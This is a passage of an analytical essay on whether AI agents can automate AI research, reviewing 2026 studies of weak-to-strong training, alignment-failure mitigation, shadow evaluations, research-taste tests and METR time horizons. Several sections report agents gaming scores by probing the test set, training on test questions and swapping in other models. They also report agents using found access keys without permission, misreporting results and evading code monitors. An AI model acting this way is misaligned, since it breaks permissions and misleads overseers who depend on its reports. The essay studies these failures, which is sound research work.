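The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. For the human comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code on a forum. They reached 0.97 over a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, used the student model's internal representations of the training examples to favour those whose labels matched the labels of similar examples, and discarded half the data.

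The difference is very large, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked far more hours. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program without limit, so they were in effect optimising against the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. People also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction to start from. In a run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

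Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on new data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The best method worked on both mathematics and programming problems. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor there. They also applied one of the leading methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The model gained half a point, which could have been chance. The group tried only one way of drawing out the large model's judgments and suspects it was not the right one. So far, there is no evidence that the agents' discoveries help at the scale where Anthropic would use them.

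### Agents' methods against the ideas of 28 researchers

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested its results more thoroughly. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had benchmarks, such as deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature, then proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip.

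The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then combined these percentages with a geometric mean. This penalises uneven progress, so a method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 per cent on another scores 20 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 42.5 per cent. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

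The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a program designed to provoke it over a multi-turn conversation. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the result did not generalise. Much of this success is therefore due to how the researchers designed the score.

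For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the study team implemented it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison between agents and human researchers as a direct contest. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not revise them, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the method with the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good it is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Anthropic's announcement of the study reports that on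 deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the matching chart in the paper compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea, and the best human idea on deception closed at least half of the gap. A fairer experiment would give people the same feedback and number of attempts as the agents.

In the later study, starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results, although different starting directions had clearly helped in the weak-to-strong study. The findings are compatible because the agents in the later study had all read a survey of published methods, so they already had plenty of human ideas.

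An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), describes an experiment closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than Sonnet 5. It could write training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 sets of data in 60 hours, and the best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap in Petri's safety scores. Anthropic's full training of the released model closed 72 per cent. A current model had thus done a useful part of the work on its successor. The work improved the successor's behaviour on ten measured failures, but nothing in the experiment made it a better researcher for the next round.

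### When the score rises for the wrong reason

An agent that searches for a higher score will sometimes find one that has nothing to do with the goal, as Eurisko did when a heuristic took credit for others' discoveries. The weak-to-strong agents found several such tricks, and none of the researchers had predicted them:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher.
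- On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which also made the teacher unnecessary.
- They trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next one.
- They changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score rose. This revealed the correct answer to that question.

The researchers fixed some of these loopholes, and the agents found others. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded a model that someone else had already post-trained. Others used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check whether agents had used forbidden training data or substituted another model, and gave the agents it caught the base model's score.

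Cheating was rarer in the study of ten failures, where a monitor read each program before it ran. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent only reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. These figures are reassuring about agents that do little to hide what they do, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursues reward more strongly could be harder to catch.

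Overfitting is harder to detect than cheating because the agent breaks no rule. A method may depend on a quirk of the data or of a small model, and the score will not show this. The weak-to-strong method that gained almost nothing on Claude Sonnet 4 may be an example. Hidden benchmarks and tests on larger models reduce the risk, but people have to decide what to hide and which differences matter.

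### Whether the gains continue

A loop can produce runaway improvement only if each round gains at least as much as the one before. Suppose the first round gains 10 points and every later round gains 70 per cent as much as the previous one. The total can never exceed 10 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 33 points. If the gains did not shrink, the total would have no limit.

No experiment here has shown which case applies over a long period. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer than the version with a fixed modifier, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have continued the gains. In the study of ten failures, the agents closed 96 per cent of the gap for one failure after trying 44 methods, but only 26 per cent for flattery after trying 221. A score with a maximum also has to level off eventually, and people then have to supply a harder test. The Darwin Gödel Machine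 rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, and Clark reports that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9 per cent by the spring of 2026.

New models can restart progress where an old one has stalled. For about a year Anthropic gave successive models the same task of speeding up a small language model's training program as much as possible. According to Clark, the average speed-up was 2.9 times in May 2025, 16.5 in November, 30 in February 2026 and 52 in April. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The rise came from replacing the agent with better ones, which Anthropic's staff and computers, with growing help from AI, produced outside the loop.

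### What agents carry to the next problem

A human researcher usually finishes a project better prepared for the next. Most tests of AI agents erase the agents' memory between tasks, so they cannot show whether agents also benefit from earlier work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their files and history from one task to the next with identical agents that started each task without them. The tasks came in related series of three to five, such as predicting electricity use from several sources. Each agent had 30 minutes per task to build a predictive model and choose a final version, which the researchers scored on hidden data.

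They measured both the final score and how early the agents found good solutions. The second measure is the best hidden score so far, averaged over the half hour. An agent that reaches 80 points after three minutes and stays there gets 72 on this measure, and one that takes fifteen minutes gets 40. The table gives the average advantage, in points, of the agents that kept their experience.

| Model | Finding good solutions early | Final score |
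|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made all five agents faster, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better results. After a quarter of the time, the experienced agents' best solutions led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution sooner, for example by reusing code.

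In another test, agents received written notes in place of their full history. The notes came either from earlier tasks in the same series or from an unrelated series. Relevant notes gave three of four models a better first solution but did not reliably improve the final one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated notes were about as useful as relevant ones for the final solution. The logs also contain cases where an agent applied an old lesson too rigidly or replaced a sound solution with one that fitted the practice data too closely.

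Agents do use records well within a single project. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that ran 74 experiments in 23 hours on one competition problem and improved its best result 18 times. When they removed the shared files in which its agents recorded plans, code and failures, the share of competitions in which it won a medal fell by 32 percentage points. Notes from a different problem are less directly useful, because the agent must judge which lessons still apply.

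Qin and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that an agent becomes a better researcher simply by doing more research, but they do not rule out learning from experience, which longer series might favour. Most comparisons were run only once, and half an hour is very little time for research. The strongest models also had the least room to improve, since they did well from a fresh start. For now, lasting improvement comes mainly from training a new model.

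### Clark's case that engineering may be enough

These limits may matter less if most AI progress consists of raising scores that people already know how to measure. Clark argues something close to this in his essay of May 2026, where he asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He thinks AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but may not need to. His argument runs roughly as follows:

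1. AI advances mainly through the cycle of enlarging and repairing systems that he and Favaro later described for Anthropic. He calls this "meat and potatoes" engineering.
2. Ideas that change the field are rare. His examples are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture of experts, which uses only part of a large model at a time.
3. Much of the remaining work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data, launching experiments and varying their settings.
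4. AI systems can now do such tasks and link them into longer projects.
5. So AI systems can probably push their own development forward, though more slowly than if they also had original ideas.

The fourth step has the most evidence. On a benchmark where agents try to reproduce published results from the original code, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 per cent in 16 months. Clark concludes that AI can automate a vast part of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is unclear how much of AI research differs from engineering. He expected that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at first well below the scale of the leading systems.

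The first two steps rest on Clark's impression of how researchers in the field spend their time. Rare ideas could account for a much larger share of progress than of time. If they took 1 per cent of the hours but produced half of the gains, automating the other 99 per cent of the work would speed up only half of the progress.

A fixed score can, however, reward a radical idea once somebody has proposed it. The transformer won acceptance partly because it raised scores on standard translation tests. But a new design may perform worse than the old one until someone has refined it, and a loop that keeps only improvements will discard it. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's helps with this but requires many more experiments. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste, since trying enough different ideas may produce equally good results.

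Clark himself called it a slightly discouraging sign that AI had produced no comparable insight in the ten years since the Go program AlphaGo played a famously original move. The proofs of famous open problems later in 2026 have weakened that objection, although a proof checker can confirm a proof far more decisively than any benchmark can confirm a good idea in AI research.

Clark's argument is most convincing where the score directly measures something people want. Faster training saves money and computing power whether or not the agent understood why its changes worked, and an 11 per cent saving on a very large training run would be worth a great deal. Many such savings could add up to fast progress even if the agents had no research judgment. The argument is weaker where a benchmark is only a proxy for the goal, as with honesty or safety.

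Wen and colleagues therefore expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. People still do most of that work, and some of it is hard to speed up. Chen and colleagues point out that a newly discovered failure has no benchmark, so agents have nothing to improve against. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so an agent would have to wait days for each score and could not try 150 methods in a weekend.

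## Research questions that no automatic score can settle

A researcher with an open question can't use a score to decide which attempts to keep. She has to judge what to try, how much evidence is enough and when to give up, and she may learn only months later whether she judged well. If AI systems are much worse at this than at raising scores, their successes so far are a poor sample of research, and the second premise of the argument for full automation fails.

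### Why research judgment is hard to train and to measure

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats research taste as a forecasting problem in which a model predicts, before anyone runs the experiments, whether an approach will yield insights or improvements. This covers the choice between projects, but researchers also use judgment during a project, for example when deciding whether a failed experiment refutes the idea behind it or was just a bad experiment.

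Companies train models to program largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so a model can practise millions of times. The outcome of a research decision may take months to appear and depends on luck and on how well people carried out the work. Nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced.

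Citations are one substitute for a reward. The forum post ranks papers by "citation velocity", the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's total citations over time. According to AI Research Brief's *700K Paper Pairs Distill Taste, Null Spaces Expose Blind Spots* (2026), a model trained on citation data for 700,000 pairs of papers judged papers better than GPT-5.2 did. Some part of taste can therefore be trained, but papers also attract citations because their topic is fashionable or their authors are famous, and a model can learn to recognize those traits instead of good research.

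Measurement is difficult for similar reasons. An open question has no answer key, so experts have to grade the work. They are expensive and often disagree. Conference reviewers are too hurried and inconsistent to replace them.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed *shadow evaluations* to avoid relying on a fixed score or a hurried reviewer. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. The group used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

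The first question was whether one can break a language model's "persona", meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The question came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test of whether they affected some behaviour it had not trained for.

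The second question came from a team at the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy has fallen but not when the data have changed harmlessly. It also had to explain why its method suited this type of model in particular.

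For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for AI chips, and open web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. The agent could start subagents, check its remaining time and money at any moment, and send drafts to AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. People stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

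Both graders rejected the papers and were confident in doing so.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

According to the reviews, the agent did a lot of work but directed it poorly. On personas, it picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful". It trained the model on text typical of each trait and then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait, which is close to circular. The agent conceded in its main result that changing the weights was no better than an existing technique. On TabPFN, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". The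 agent offered another alarm that did not use the model's internals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of chip time and repaired nearly everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The one fault they could not fix was in the scaffold. Their success with repairs surprised the study's collaborators. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

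The graders also liked the literature reviews and found the first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas. One grader found a result on personas interesting. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the *style* of such answers did not have this effect.

The agents also didn't misreport their results in any significant way. They dropped marketable claims when the data contradicted them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case before the final draft. In the TabPFN run, a late experiment seemed to overturn the negative finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.

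### Five ways the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs and found five recurring failures. The first was poor judgment of what a publishable result requires. The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It tested the first method, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

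The agents also responded to criticism without imagination. In the TabPFN run, the AI reviewer raised the same objection as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing could work. The agent revised the paper over ten rounds of review, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and each round ended in a "weak reject". David Africa, who graded the personas paper, noticed that the agent replaced each hypothesis it gave up with a smaller and duller one.

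A researcher with no new idea can still recognise a dead end and start again, but the agents did this only for individual experiments and never for the whole project. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then never changed direction again, though it had more than a hundred hours left. It used subagents for other work throughout and could have given the question to one that knew nothing of the failed attempts. But the task required a paper and gave no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the agent to write up a negative result.

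Both agents managed their resources badly. They spent less than half of their model credits, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. One declared its project finished seven hours before a deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

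The last failure was that the agents lost track of their instructions as the runs went on. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best AI reviewing tool available to it, but only one agent used its credit.

The study's collaborators disagree about the cause of the uncreative responses. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they became locked into an early belief. The cause affects how easy the problem would be to fix. A scaffold that forced a fresh start every day might free an agent from an early belief, but it would not give ideas to an agent that had none.

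### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of the study

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the group gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold made by the model's own developer. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper made no new contribution. It did improve on the first run by finding a dataset with real changes to test its alarm on, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

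The repeat doesn't rule out a faulty scaffold. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, cites an outside expert who thinks tighter control by the scaffold would solve some of the problems. Before the runs, most of the study's collaborators also thought a better scaffold might help. After the pilot runs, the group had already asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, an error much like the agents', and none of the changes fixed the main problems.

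Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied two papers in five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers they were grading, and they had their own preferred answers. Africa added in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint a neutral reviewer could not have made. Still, most of the objections, such as that conclusions don't follow from the evidence, do not depend on the grader's taste, and the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of them too.

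The models tested in the study have also since been overtaken by newer ones. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan more runs with newer models and better scaffolds. Meanwhile, other groups have published larger tests, some with stronger models.

### Papers that look better than the work behind them

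Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, asked what happens when reviewers can see the code and logs behind a machine-written paper. Three agents, given only brief guidelines, each researched 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 apiece. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers, written using Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference averaged 5.42 on the same scale.

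That near-tie means little, because the AI reviewer's scores barely separated good human papers from bad ones. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points. The researchers then checked every paper by hand and found that reported results did not match the agent's own output in 5 per cent of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31 per cent of those by Claude Code and 77 per cent of those by Kimi Code with K2.5. Codex's papers were the most careful, but many were pilot studies too small to be conclusive. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

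A smaller study from January 2026, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* by Trehan and Chopra, describes four attempts to have a chain of agents write a machine-learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper accepted at an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. The agents' recurring faults included declaring success despite obvious failure and drifting from the planned method to a simpler one when the work got hard.

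The models in these studies date from early 2026 or before. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in October, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the follow-ups, including this one, have no single number to improve, so the agent must first work out which experiment would answer the question. Each scientist also listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet, and the agents saw the full list.

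This is easier than a shadow evaluation in one respect, because a person has chosen the direction and defined success. Even so, none of the 135 papers by nine agents met all the conditions. Most failed on integrity, usually because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents had no time limit and could resume work up to five times, yet they averaged only about 14 hours per paper. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that the agents checked their own work leniently, backtracked too little, and tended to shrink the task without saying so. Agents behaved very similarly in the shadow evaluations.

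The zero is less conclusive than it looks, because a paper had to pass every item on its list and each agent tried only 15 problems. An agent that passed each item 95 per cent of the time, independently, would pass every item on a 30-item list only 21 per cent of the time. An agent with a true success rate of 18 per cent would still fail all 15 problems about one time in twenty.

Models differed widely on the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work, although *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same papers, notes that it graded each paper four times and had to cite evidence for every verdict. A paper fails the check if its description doesn't match its code, even if the mismatch was unintentional. This strict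 rule probably explains much of the contrast with the shadow evaluations, where people found no significant misreporting.

### The same model on questions with checkable answers

GPT-6 Astra's failures in *Into the Unknown* do not come from a weak grasp of physics. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading specialist up to about a day. Without hints, GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent of the final answers right, at less than $3 a problem.

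The two tests differ in length as well as openness, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of judgment. A follow-up paper takes a scientist far longer than a day, which gives the agent more chances to go wrong. But the gap between 98 per cent and zero is a clear reason not to infer from a model's success on the physics problems that it is ready to do physics research.

Even a fixed score is not always enough for agents to succeed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could measure their progress and ran experiments that used thousands of dollars of chip time, but their best attempts achieved 15 per cent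 of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, and matching one that good may be an unfair target. Still, the result suggests that agents are much better at refining a method when they can build on existing ideas than when they need a new one.

### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

All of these tests mix judgment with months of other work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure one part of judgment separately by showing models two proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers prefer.

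Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to find attacks that a company's tests have missed. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. At first they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some of the disagreements had arisen because one person misread the text. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgments made with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which such a judgment put the two at least two points apart. They estimate that another expert would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time on these pairs.

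The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. All the others were within the range that guessing would produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other work.

Fable 5's lead may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score within about 5 points of 50 per cent. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60 per cent. But guessing would not explain why Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

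The models fell short partly because they rewarded proposals merely for answering the question they were written for. Both the models and the researchers had instructions not to do this. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the other 18, whose proposals came from the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs when the question was hidden, and therefore think that future models could catch up with the experts.

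It is also unclear how good the experts' judgment was. One reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that the models could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with fairly junior researchers, not whether the preferred project would have turned out better. A model with excellent taste would score badly if it disagreed with them.

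### A lasting gap or a lag

One reading of this evidence is that AI systems will remain weak at research judgment long after they become good at other skills. Reinforcement learning works best when rewards are quick and clear, and the rewards for research choices are neither. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on general tests of agents, yet scored near chance on *TASTE*. The agents in *Into the Unknown* also had much the same trouble with backtracking as the older agents in the shadow evaluations. If judgment improved in step with general ability, both results should have been better.

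The other reading is that judgment is months or a few years behind engineering and will catch up. Engineering also looked like a barrier until recently, when the collaborators wrongly predicted endless errors. Several of the five failures, such as ignoring a page limit or stopping early, are lapses in managing a long task that training could plausibly correct. Longer reasoning has already helped. In pilot runs of the shadow evaluations without it, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders.

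More direct measures of judgment also show some progress. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, an online essay, cites an Anthropic comparison based on real research sessions. Judges preferred the next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 to the researcher's own in 50 per cent of cases, and the one proposed by Claude Mythos in 60 per cent. Choosing the next step in a project that a person has set up is a smaller decision than choosing the project, but it is the kind of decision that went wrong in the shadow evaluations. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D, a much broader category than judgment, were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

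Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own staff's work give broadly similar results. An early attempt to hand one researcher's tasks to AI failed on every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on a larger set of tasks, which included planning research projects. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

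The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations could settle the question sooner than people expect if they are as good as they looked. They never accepted a bad draft in the agents' own review process. A reviewer that reliably recognised good research could provide the missing reward, which would let companies train research judgment much as they train programming. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected anything. One of the external AI tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A simple test would be to send the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak papers, with the code attached, and see whether they could tell them apart.

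Repeated shadow evaluations on fresh questions would help to show whether the gap is a lag or is lasting. If it is a lag, grades should climb from 1 or 2 towards 4 or 5 as models improve, without a new scaffold for each question, and agents should begin to abandon failing projects while they still have time to start others. If it is lasting, grades should stay low while scores on checkable problems keep rising, and agents should improve only where someone has written out what a good answer must contain. Evaluators could also force agents to restart. If that made the papers much better, the main fault would be that agents stick to their first idea, which a scaffold could easily correct.

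A better test of taste would carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, though people would still have to judge which results were worth having. Carrying out both was impractical when every project took a person months, but agents that can do all the engineering make it practical, at least for research that runs on a computer. The outcomes would also be training data that no one has had before, so there is reason to expect some progress on judgment even if better judgment does not follow automatically from other abilities.

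The second premise appears false for the systems tested so far, since their success at tasks with a fixed score did not carry over to open questions. It is much less certain how long this will remain true, because nearly all the measurements come from a single year. In their essay on the shadow evaluations, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up work that is easy to check, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubt that this alone will bring explosive progress.

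## Extending a trend to full automation

The third premise of the argument for full automation is that AI will keep improving until it gains whatever abilities it still lacks, possibly including research judgment. People who defend this premise usually start from a chart that METR first published in March 2025. It plots the time horizons of successive AI models, meaning the length of task that each model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and business people repost the chart constantly, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

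### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took about 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip. A program scores every task.

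The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so success half the time is a more demanding standard for a model than it sounds.

Kwa and colleagues then ran 13 models about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run had to reach roughly human performance, and partial progress earned nothing. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

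p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 per cent. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β). A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 would succeed at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of hour-long tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

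Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest, at 59 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 212 days since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person. People often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

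### Why the 80 per cent horizon is much shorter

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks half the time, but it reached 80 per cent only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). This model's two figures fit a β close to 1, which makes the 80 per cent horizon about a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

The gap is wide because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It reaches an 80 per cent success rate only on much shorter tasks, because fewer of those are too hard for it.

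The 80 per cent horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50 per cent horizon, so it follows the same path about two doublings later. Horizons for higher reliability would lag much further behind. If the formula held at the extreme and β were 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't report such figures because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. But such figures matter for research because a long project depends on hundreds of small steps, and an undetected error in one can spoil the rest.

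### METR's update of November 2026

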